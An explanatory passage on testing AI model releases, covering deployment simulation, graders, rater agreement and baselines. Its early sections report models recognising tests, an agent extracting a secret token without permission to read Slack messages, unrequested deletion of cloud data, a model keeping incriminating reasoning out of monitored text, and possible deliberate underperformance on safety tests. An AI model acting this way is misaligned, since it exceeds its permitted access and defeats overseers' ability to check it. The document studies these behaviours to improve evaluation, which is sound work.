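A team can check the environment before launch by simulating the incumbent and comparing the result with the incumbent's known behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation of GPT-5.5 had a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user. OpenAI also compared simulations of the candidate and the incumbent, so that errors common to both would cancel.

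These improvements changed the simulation so much that OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 in April. It said it would make such checks a priority in future. If a team rebuilds its method at every release, nobody can judge how accurate its forecasts were, so it should probably keep the old version running long enough to check them.

### Models that recognise a test

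*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any gate and then behave worse with users. Test results can also be worse than behaviour in real use, since a model may act carelessly if it treats nothing in the test as real.

Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used a monitor to search the model's written reasoning for *metagaming*, meaning thoughts about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

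| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most false alarms in real use involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

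A model can recognise a test when asked about it without acting on that knowledge. The model classified nearly all the mathematics problems as tests, but it rarely thought about grading while solving them, and knowing that a problem comes from a competition doesn't make the problem easier. The high recognition rates in the tests for scheming and cheating are more worrying, because those tests are supposed to show what a model does when it isn't trying to please a grader.

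Using real conversations can reduce this problem in other tests too. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional evaluations already use real messages. The comparison above doesn't include the Challenging Prompts tests, so it doesn't show that deployment simulation is more realistic than those.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and its next step depends on the files and error messages it gets back. The original files may have changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

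OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools. This simulator has access to the original session and a copy of the code as it was at the time. It can run some commands in that copy, look up past tool responses and read from certain network services, but it can't change anything outside that copy.

The researchers tested the simulation's realism by showing a judge model two continuations of the same session, one real and one simulated, and asking which was real. With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all the extra information, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family, the rate was 42%, with a newer model as the judge. A fixed simulator may become less convincing as judges improve, and the simulation as a whole may also become less convincing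 to the model being tested.

OpenAI has used the method to forecast how coding agents would behave inside the company. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found increases of similar size. OpenAI still released the model in July 2026, noting that such actions remained rare.

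OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for the next model, Astra, and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, it extracted a secret token from a running service and used the token to read Slack messages.

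Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those came from a mixture of models, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the simulation. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model voiced suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that voiced awareness doesn't explain the improvement, though a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

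Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found even higher rates of voiced awareness in its own tests of Astra, from 41% to 51% depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. Given this awareness and its short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

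Researchers outside the large AI companies rarely have access to recent private conversations. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, which is better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close release decision.

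Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate, even though they were recorded before that model existed. But 95% of the forecasts were only within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were much larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they offer little evidence about long tasks.

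Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates artificial conversations to look for serious misbehaviour. The two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This may be because ordinary chats reveal something about more dangerous tendencies, or because common faults, such as made-up facts, largely determine both rankings. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

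### What past conversations leave out

Deployment simulation is a poor way to look for rare, catastrophic failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. By the 3/*n* rule, ruling out much rarer faults would take a very large random sample. Teams could sample more heavily from risky conversations and adjust the estimates afterwards, but OpenAI still regards adversarial testing as necessary.

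Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the current model lacks. If a new version of the online shop's assistant can issue refunds, last month's chats will contain no attempts to trick it into issuing one. Adding more of those chats won't help, so the shop has to write new tests or have people try the feature before release.

The simulation can also miss faults in the surrounding software. For example, a test that supplied the stored conversation directly to the model would have missed the Claude Code caching bug.

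Privacy limits the sample further. OpenAI's ChatGPT study used only conversations from people who allowed the company to use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files, so a fault that affected only uploaded spreadsheets would not have appeared. OpenAI also removed identifying details, which may have distorted some results. The simulation showed an increase in fabricated facts for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models it was comparing.

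Finally, many of the graders depend on readable reasoning for signs that a model knew a statement was false or meant to get around a restriction. Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and has more control over what it writes there. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, described the combination of these traits and evaluation awareness as worrying.

This makes the fall from 73 serious flags to 34 harder to interpret. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the reasoning, so some of the fall could be due to reasoning that Astra didn't write down. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning. But if a model deliberately did poor work on a safety test, its actions alone might look like an honest mistake.

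## Human evaluation and automated graders

A simulated release can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, and the results depend on who or what grades them. Teams often use models as graders because people are slow and expensive, but someone still has to check the models' grades against human grades, and human graders often disagree with each other.

### Panels, experts and explorers

A *rating panel* is a group of people who score many outputs under the same instructions. A panel can measure how often a fault occurs if its members can recognize the fault. Ordinary shoppers can tell whether a reply about a late parcel is clear and polite, but probably not whether advice about mixing two cleaning products is safe.

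Expert review can catch that kind of error, but it takes much longer. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare AI models' work with that of human experts, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

In *open-ended exploration*, people use the system however they like and look for problems. They can find faults that nobody thought to list, as when testers felt that something was off about GPT-4o in April 2025. They can't tell how common a fault is, because they chose their own inputs. Once they find one, the team can define it and ask a panel or experts to measure it.

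### A rating study, step by step

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether a candidate handles complaints better than the incumbent. The team starts by writing down the question and the decision that depends on it. The question needs to be specific enough to have a clear answer, such as "Does the candidate offer the right remedy at least as often as the incumbent?" rather than "Is the candidate good?" If the answer is no, the team can stop the release.

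Next, the team draws complaints at random from recent chats and has both versions reply to each. Examples picked by an employee would partly reflect what that employee finds interesting. Some important complaints may be too rare to appear often in a random sample, so the team can draw extra ones and report those results separately.

Raters should know enough to answer the question they are given. Customers can rate tone, but someone who knows the refund policy should judge whether a remedy follows it. Before the real ratings begin, all raters practise on replies from outside the sample, and the team rewrites any instruction that they interpreted differently.

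The *rubric* lists what raters should check, such as "gives the correct deadline for returns". Specific criteria work better than broad ones like "is accurate". In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had models grade 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one with a convincing error. On a measure where 1 means the correct answer always scores higher and 0.5 means the grader is guessing, detailed rubrics reached 0.792 on the hardest pairs. Removing the criteria about specific facts lowered this to 0.662 and raised the share of tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

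Even a specific rubric covers only the errors its author expected. In one of Farrow and colleagues' examples, a reply recommending a hundred times the safe dose scored about the same as the safe reply. It therefore makes sense to give human raters a place to report serious problems the rubric doesn't mention.

The team then chooses between *absolute scores*, where a rater grades one reply at a time, and *side-by-side choice*, where a rater sees both replies and picks the better one. Small differences are easier to see side by side, but the better reply may still be unacceptable. Absolute scores let the team check a fixed limit, such as no more than 2% wrong remedies. But strict and lenient raters use the scale differently, so the team should have the same rater grade both replies to a complaint.

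Raters shouldn't know which version wrote a reply, because staff who worked on the candidate may favour it. The order of the replies should be random, because one version may gain from always coming first. Perfect blinding is difficult because replies can reveal which model wrote them. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A team can check how well the blinding worked by asking raters to guess which version wrote each reply.

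The right number of raters per reply depends on whether the replies or people's opinions of them vary more. Even a team that wants only one rating per reply should have a second person rate some of the replies, since it can't otherwise measure how much raters agree.

The team also needs a rule for disagreements between raters. It can take a majority vote, ask a senior colleague to decide, or report the split. In each case, it should keep the original ratings, because a settled label looks more certain than it is. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, the two physicians' agreement with each other was only 0.756, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the final labels' agreement with each physician was 0.858 and 0.898.

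Before anyone sees a rating, the team writes down which replies it will exclude, how it will count ties, which slices it will report and what result will stop the release. If it made these choices afterwards, it could probably find a scoring method that favoured the candidate.

### Lessons from machine translation

*Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) examined 4,004 comparisons between machine translation systems, which Microsoft had collected over two years. Raters scored translations from 0 to 100, and each system in a comparison had about 600 ratings. For English to French, comparisons of this size could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points, but the median difference was 1.2. Most of the comparisons were too small to show which system was better.

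Wei and colleagues suggested checking results at planned points and stopping early if the answer was clear. Unplanned checks are risky because, if two systems are equally good, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false difference. The researchers therefore planned three checks with a stricter threshold (p < 0.0221), and stopped if a comparison looked unlikely to show a difference. In simulations, this method achieved with about 990 ratings what had previously taken 1,200.

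Later work found that it also matters which rater judges which outputs. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked individual errors instead of giving an overall score. They used these ratings to simulate smaller studies and calculated how often a repeat study would put the systems in the same order wherever the first study had found a significant difference. For English to German, having the same person rate every system's translation of a document roughly doubled that probability. With a fixed budget, rating each document once was better than rating half as many documents twice.

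That advice comes from trained experts who follow detailed rules, and it may not apply to more contested judgements. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) analysed DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. By one measure, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaved across items. Few product teams could afford 100 raters per item for every release.

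### Measuring agreement

Two raters can agree often simply because they both pass nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict. Suppose two raters agree on 90 of 100 answers and each passes 90:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails |
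|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 85 | 5 |
| First rater fails | 5 | 5 |

If each rater passed 90% of answers at random, they would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is much lower than the 90% raw agreement because, as the table shows, each rater found ten failures but they agreed on only five. This matters because a release gate depends mostly on finding failures. If each rater had passed half the answers, with the same 90% agreement, kappa would be 0.80.

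In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), which tested a search system for engineering documents, two pairs of raters had similar agreement rates but different kappas. One pair agreed on 76.7% of items, with a kappa of 0.51, and the other agreed on 77.2%, with a kappa of 0.36.

Measured agreement between raters also depends on the statistic used. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people rated the correctness of a student-policy chatbot's answers from 0 to 2, and all three gave the same score on only 55.8% of items. Krippendorff's alpha, which gives partial credit for close scores, was 0.687. Fleiss' kappa, a kappa for several raters, was lower because it treats a 1 and a 2 as a complete disagreement. A team should choose its statistic in advance and publish the counts as well.

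### When experts disagree

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses criteria written by physicians to grade AI replies to health questions. To test automated graders, OpenAI also had physicians judge whether replies met 34 common criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Agreement was not strong, because 77% of the judgements were positive and physicians would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was just under 0.4.

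Few of the disagreements came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but only a little, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation.

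They attribute most of the variation to individual cases and conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. Their main figure for this, 81.8%, is weaker evidence than it looks because it also includes real differences in quality between replies, which physicians may well have agreed about.

Some raters disagree because one of them has overlooked a sentence or misunderstood the rubric, and would change the rating if someone pointed this out. Other disagreements would remain however long the raters discussed them. For example, one physician may want a chatbot to send every worried parent to a doctor, while another thinks this fills clinics with healthy children. A clearer rubric can specify which policy they should both apply without resolving their disagreement about which is right.

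Asking people to rate some items twice helps to separate mistakes from differences in values. *Contrastive ESA* (2026), a study of translation ratings, measures how well raters agree with themselves and with each other. Disagreement is probably noise if raters contradict their own earlier scores, but if they are consistent and groups of raters still differ, an average would hide the difference. For example, a mean score of 3 out of 5 could come from customers who all found a reply mediocre, or from some who liked it and others who found it insulting. The team should report such groups separately and decide openly whose standard the gate applies.

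GDPval shows how much experienced professionals can disagree when they grade whole pieces of work. The study covered 44 occupations and included 220 tasks for detailed grading. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three experts compared each result with a human professional's work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in 47.6% of comparisons. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called a tie. Random verdicts would agree 50% of the time if wins and losses were equally common and nobody called a tie.

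Experts agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) similarly reports that agreement about AI research assistants was highest when the systems were very different. A candidate usually resembles the incumbent, so a team should measure agreement on those two versions rather than rely on a figure from an easier comparison.

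Raw agreement can overstate how consistent reviewers are when most of their answers are the same. In their medical study, Farrow and colleagues planted errors in replies to HealthBench questions and asked 12 clinical reviewers, including five doctors, whether each error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers examined each of 117 pairs of replies. The reviewers answered yes in 80.3% of reviews and agreed on 69.2% of pairs. At that rate of yes answers, chance agreement is about 68%, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is only about 0.03.

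The reviews still have value. The researchers had tried to make every error serious, which left little variation for the reviewers to agree about. Going by the percentages, both reviewers considered the error important in 76 pairs, and at least one did in 112. For a medical tool, a team might reasonably investigate all 112.

### Checking an automated grader

A team checks an automated grader by running it on outputs that people have labelled. *Sensitivity* is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound answers that it passes. Overall accuracy can be misleading because, if 3% of answers fail, a grader that passes everything is right 97% of the time. As with test items, the team should hold back some labelled outputs for the final check.

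JHealthBench-L sets rules for choosing a grader and tests the candidates on 997 items labelled by physicians. It excludes any grader whose answers are still unreadable more than 1% of the time after ten retries, or whose three runs agree on less than 90% of items. Among graders shown to be less than 0.03 worse than the best, it prefers one that the researchers can run themselves, and otherwise the cheapest.

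HealthBench's main score for graders was a form of *macro F1*, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" criteria so that a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common answer. GPT-4.1, its original grader, scored 0.709 against physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample of the same data before using GPT-4.1 to grade Google's AI Overviews, and got 0.707. Repeating the check on a sample takes little work and shows whether a grader still performs as reported.

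A grader can agree with physicians as well as they agree with each other and still be too lenient. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B as a grader, which scored 0.698 on HealthBench's physician labels, compared with 0.672 for the physicians themselves. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for specific conversations, and the gap differed for other criteria. *MeditronFO* therefore compared models only when the same grader had scored them. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a stricter grader passed fewer criteria for every model tested. Switching to a stricter grader can push a sound candidate below a fixed pass mark, even if the ranking of models doesn't change.

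Automated graders also have several known biases:

- They may favour models from their own developer. GDPval's grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time overall but did worse on capable OpenAI models.
- Length can influence them. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark described in *InclusionMed* (2026), adjusts its scores for the length of the reply.
- They may prefer whichever answer comes first. A team can run each comparison in both orders and see whether the verdict changes.
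- Small changes in their instructions can change their grades, so the instructions need a version number like any other part of the system.

Comparing an automated grader with human raters on only a few items gives an imprecise estimate of how often they agree. In *ProactBench* (2026), a GPT-5.4 grader gave the same grade as most human raters on 29 of 45 items (64.4%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%.

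### Correcting a failure rate

Suppose an automated grader flags 4% of the shop assistant's answers, and earlier checks found a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. The true failure rate isn't 4%, because the grader misses some failures and flags some sound answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen developed in 1978 for medical screening tests:

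true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that gives (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78, or about 2.6%. In 10,000 answers, there would be about 256 real failures, and the grader would flag 205 of them. It would also flag 195 (2%) of the 9,744 sound answers, so nearly half of its 400 flags would be false alarms.

When failures are rare, the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.98, the corrected rate would be 3.8%, and at 0.97 it would be 1.3%. Estimating a specificity of 0.98 to within one percentage point takes about 750 answers that humans have labeled sound. Grading another million answers automatically wouldn't reduce the uncertainty in specificity.

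### Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect grader

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this correction into a release test. People label a small calibration set, and the team uses it to estimate the grader's sensitivity (*s*) and false-alarm rate (*f*, or 1 minus specificity). The grader then scores a much larger set of *n* answers.

Let *t* be the highest failure rate that the team will accept. If a version fails at exactly that rate, the grader should flag a share

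*b* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*.

The version passes only if the flagged share is below *b* by a safety allowance. For a 5% risk of passing a version that fails at exactly the limit, the allowance is

1.645 × √[ *b*(1 − *b*)/*n* + *t*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀ ],

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of failures and sound answers in the calibration set. The first term under the root covers luck in the large set. The other two cover uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

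Suppose the shop will accept a failure rate of up to 5%, and the grader flags 4% of 10,000 answers. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, *b* is 5.9%. The verdict then depends on the calibration set:

| Calibration set | Flagged share must be below | Verdict at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored: the grader's error rates treated as exact | 5.5% | Pass |
| 100 failures and 500 sound answers | 4.8% | Pass |
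| 20 failures and 100 sound answers | 3.6% | Hold |

The smallest set leaves too much uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. If the grader caught 16 of 20 failures, its sensitivity could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. If it flagged two of 100 sound answers, its false-alarm rate could be between 0.2% and 7%. With a sensitivity of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, if the grader flagged 4% of answers, 6.8% would actually fail, which is over the shop's limit. A team that ignored this uncertainty would run a higher risk of false release than the 5% it reported.

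Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot replies, and the rate of false certification stayed at about the intended 5%. The guarantee is approximate, and they warn that it may be less accurate when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare. It also assumes that the human labels are correct, so it can't settle cases where people disagree about what counts as safe.

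Feng and colleagues call the statistical power lost by having to estimate the grader's error rates the *oracle gap*. The gap can be so large that the grader isn't worth using, because if people label a random sample of answers anyway, the team could estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. The paper derives a condition for when using the grader gives a more powerful test than human labels alone. The shop's grader doesn't meet this condition at a true failure rate of 2.6%, but a grader with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 would.

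Lee and colleagues found a similar limit when estimating how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. On data from Chatbot Arena, none of seven automated graders gave more precise estimates than the same number of human labels used directly. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, gave more precise estimates than the human labels.

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it for the difference in the grader's scores between that sample and the large set. Feng and colleagues found that it usually had more statistical power than their own test, though it reveals less about the grader's errors. Lee and colleagues point out that it can be biased if the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the large set. A team that adds known failures to its calibration set is therefore better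 off with the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided the added failures are no easier to spot than ordinary ones.

### Comparing two versions with the same grader

A gate often depends more on the difference between two versions' failure rates than on either rate alone. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a grader's biases cancel in such a comparison if they stay the same for both versions, unless the change falls entirely within the grader's blind spots. The formula above mostly supports this. If sensitivity and specificity don't change, the measured difference has the right direction but is smaller than the real one. For the shop's grader, it would be 78% of the real difference.

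Kaplan also recommends a *null test*, which compares two independent samples from the same version. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change is only noise. In Kaplan's experiments with two small models, most of the noise came from variation in the models' answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

An automated grader's biases can differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but an automated grader put it 12.7 points behind. The grader was much worse at recognising both right and wrong answers from Gemma than from Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, at 33 points. Prediction-powered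 inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points.

A candidate and an incumbent are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the shop might see a smaller problem. But if an update makes replies longer or more confident, the grader may start to make different mistakes. Fiedler recommends estimating the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version before applying the same correction to both. Finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the grader is equally reliable for both versions. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and this check found no clear difference, but the grader's raw scores put Gemma 4.6 points behind.

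## Choosing the baseline

Even if a grader treats every version alike, a score of 86% means little until the team compares it with something. There are five main choices of baseline:

- The *incumbent* is what users have now, so this comparison shows what would change for them on release day.
- A *frozen older version* is a past release that the team keeps unchanged, to measure change over many releases.
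- A *human baseline* is the score that people get on the same task.
- The *simplest workable alternative* is the cheapest thing that could do the job, such as a search box for the help pages.
- An *absolute floor* is a fixed score that every version must reach, however the others do. Limits on severe harm work this way.

Suppose the online shop's candidate handles 86% of a sample of requests correctly. The scores below are invented and ignore sampling error.

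| Baseline | Its score | Candidate's lead | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 84% | +2 | Release |
| Version frozen in January | 89% | −3 | Hold, and find out what went wrong since January |
| Trained staff | 92% | −6 | Keep the staff |
| Help-page search with a parcel tracker | 83% | +3 | Release only if three points justify the running cost |
| Floor | 80% | +6 | Release |

If the shop compared the candidate only with the incumbent, it would announce an improvement to customers who had better service in January. The candidate is still the better of the two, but given the January result, the shop could also consider going back to the system it used then.

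The simple alternative is easy to skip because someone has to build it just for the comparison. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) cites research in which, at the same budget, agent software that had evolved through repeated edits did not consistently beat the plainer method of spending more computation on each answer.

Testing a weak alternative also helps to check whether the suite can detect differences. *Through the looking glass*, an article about drug trials, explains that a trial meant to show "no worse" has no internal check that it could have detected a difference. Evaluation suites have the same problem, since any two versions look equal on a saturated suite, which biases the test towards release. European drug regulators suggest adding a placebo group to such trials where possible. The shop can more easily run a version it knows is poor. If that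 version scores as well as the incumbent, the suite can't support a claim that the candidate is no worse.

### A fair comparison

A difference in scores shows the effect of an update only if both versions are tested with the same items, tools, grader and token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write). If the candidate runs at high reasoning effort and the incumbent at medium, the extra reasoning may explain the whole gain. The serving hardware should also match, unless the release changes it.

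Prompts are harder to equalise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to always keep the grading the same, but to decide whether to use the same prompts based on the purpose of the test. If a prompt works badly with a model, evaluators learn little about what the model could do with a better one. The shop's engineers may have spent a year adjusting their prompt to suit the old model, which puts a new model at a disadvantage. If they write a new prompt for the new model only, the old model is at a disadvantage instead.

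The shop can handle this by testing all four combinations, with equal time spent tuning a prompt for each model:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 84% | 79% |
| Prompt tuned for that model | 85% | 86% |

Changing only the model would lower the score by five points, and a team that tested only that change would hold back a sound candidate. The release the shop is considering changes both the model and the prompt, which raises the score from 84% to 86%, so the gate should use that comparison. However, the shop could gain one of those two points by tuning the prompt for its current model. If the new model costs twice as much to run, keeping the current model and tuning its prompt may be the better choice.

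Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because a result for the model alone may not represent how the system performs in use. They acknowledge the drawback that the model then gets credit for the software around it.

To keep prompt tuning from inflating the final score, the International Network suggests using two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With a suite of 500 items, that leaves only about 100 to 150 for the final result. The network treats these shares as a rule of thumb, and a team with plenty of items can use a smaller share for tuning.

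### What happens when companies swap models

In October 2026, the technology publication VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees, and 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working product in the past year while keeping the surrounding application (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of engineering beyond changing the model, and 13% said it took almost no effort.

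Of these respondents, 55% said the new model did as well as the old one or better. The other 45% said either that performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or that the company went back to the original model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with. Box now tests models together with the software around them.

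These figures are only a rough guide. The October survey had no questions about why companies swapped models, whether the new model was cheaper or which parts needed rework, so some of the 45% may have knowingly accepted a weaker model to save money. Respondents also judged performance themselves, without a common measure. The June survey in the same series had 101 self-selected respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. If October's sample was about that size, fewer than 50 people answered the questions about swaps, and sampling error alone could move the 45% by about 14 points either way.

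### What a human baseline has to report

A human baseline depends on which humans the team tests. Burnell and colleagues want to compare AI with human abilities in general, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, where experts are often the most informative comparison. The shop would want to test its own trained staff.

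Under STREAM, a report with a human baseline must give at least the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how the evaluators recruited and motivated participants, how long participants actually spent, how uncertain the scores are and how the human test differed from the AI test. Burnell and colleagues add that people and AI systems should get the same instructions, response format and tools.

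Published baselines often omit these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images. Forty-nine had a human baseline and 47 gave a numerical score, but only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

Tired or rushed participants lower the baseline and make the AI system look better by comparison. Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty about the baseline. In a made-up example in STREAM, 15 experts score 62% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. An AI system that scored 68% on that test could be better or worse than such experts.

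If there is no human baseline, STREAM (McCaslin et al.) requires an explanation and some other point of comparison. It warns about using other AI models for this, because as those models become more capable, a new model can look unremarkable beside them even when its ability is dangerous in absolute terms.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the shop lets each release score up to one point lower than the last, because customers wouldn't notice one point. After ten releases, the assistant could be ten points worse even though every release passed.

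Medical researchers call this *bio-creep*. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, and the treatment that passes that trial may be slightly worse again. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the same concern about heart stents and valves when researchers compare each generation only with the one before, as many software teams do with releases.

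Ten points is the worst case. If releases gain a point as often as they lose one, most of the changes will cancel. Steady decline is more likely when something keeps pushing scores down, such as pressure to cut costs.

A rising average can also hide a loss in one slice. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) study systems in which a language model repeatedly edits a prompt and a rule decides whether to deploy each edit. They prove that losses can accumulate if the rule checks each slice only against the incumbent. For example, a rule might require every edit to raise the average of two slices by one point but let either slice fall by five. Fourteen edits could all pass while one slice falls from 90% to 20% and the other rises from 2% to 100%, raising the average from 46% to 60%. Applying the same five-point limit to the total drop from the starting version would have stopped the decline after five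 points.

This sequence is contrived, but Hamm and Zhang also simulated random edits that often helped some slices and hurt others. When they checked slices against the incumbent, at least one slice fell more than 20 points below its starting level in 20–58% of runs. When they checked against the starting version, this happened in under 1% of runs. With that check, however, the average score improved by 13 to 20 points less than when they accepted any edit that raised it.

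### Frozen references, loss budgets and recertification

A *frozen reference* limits the total loss, however many releases follow. Hamm and Zhang show that this limit is the tolerated loss plus twice the largest measurement error. If the shop tolerates a loss of one point and its scores are accurate to within two, no slice can end up more than five points below the reference. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends that trials of migraine drugs base the tolerated loss at least partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials.

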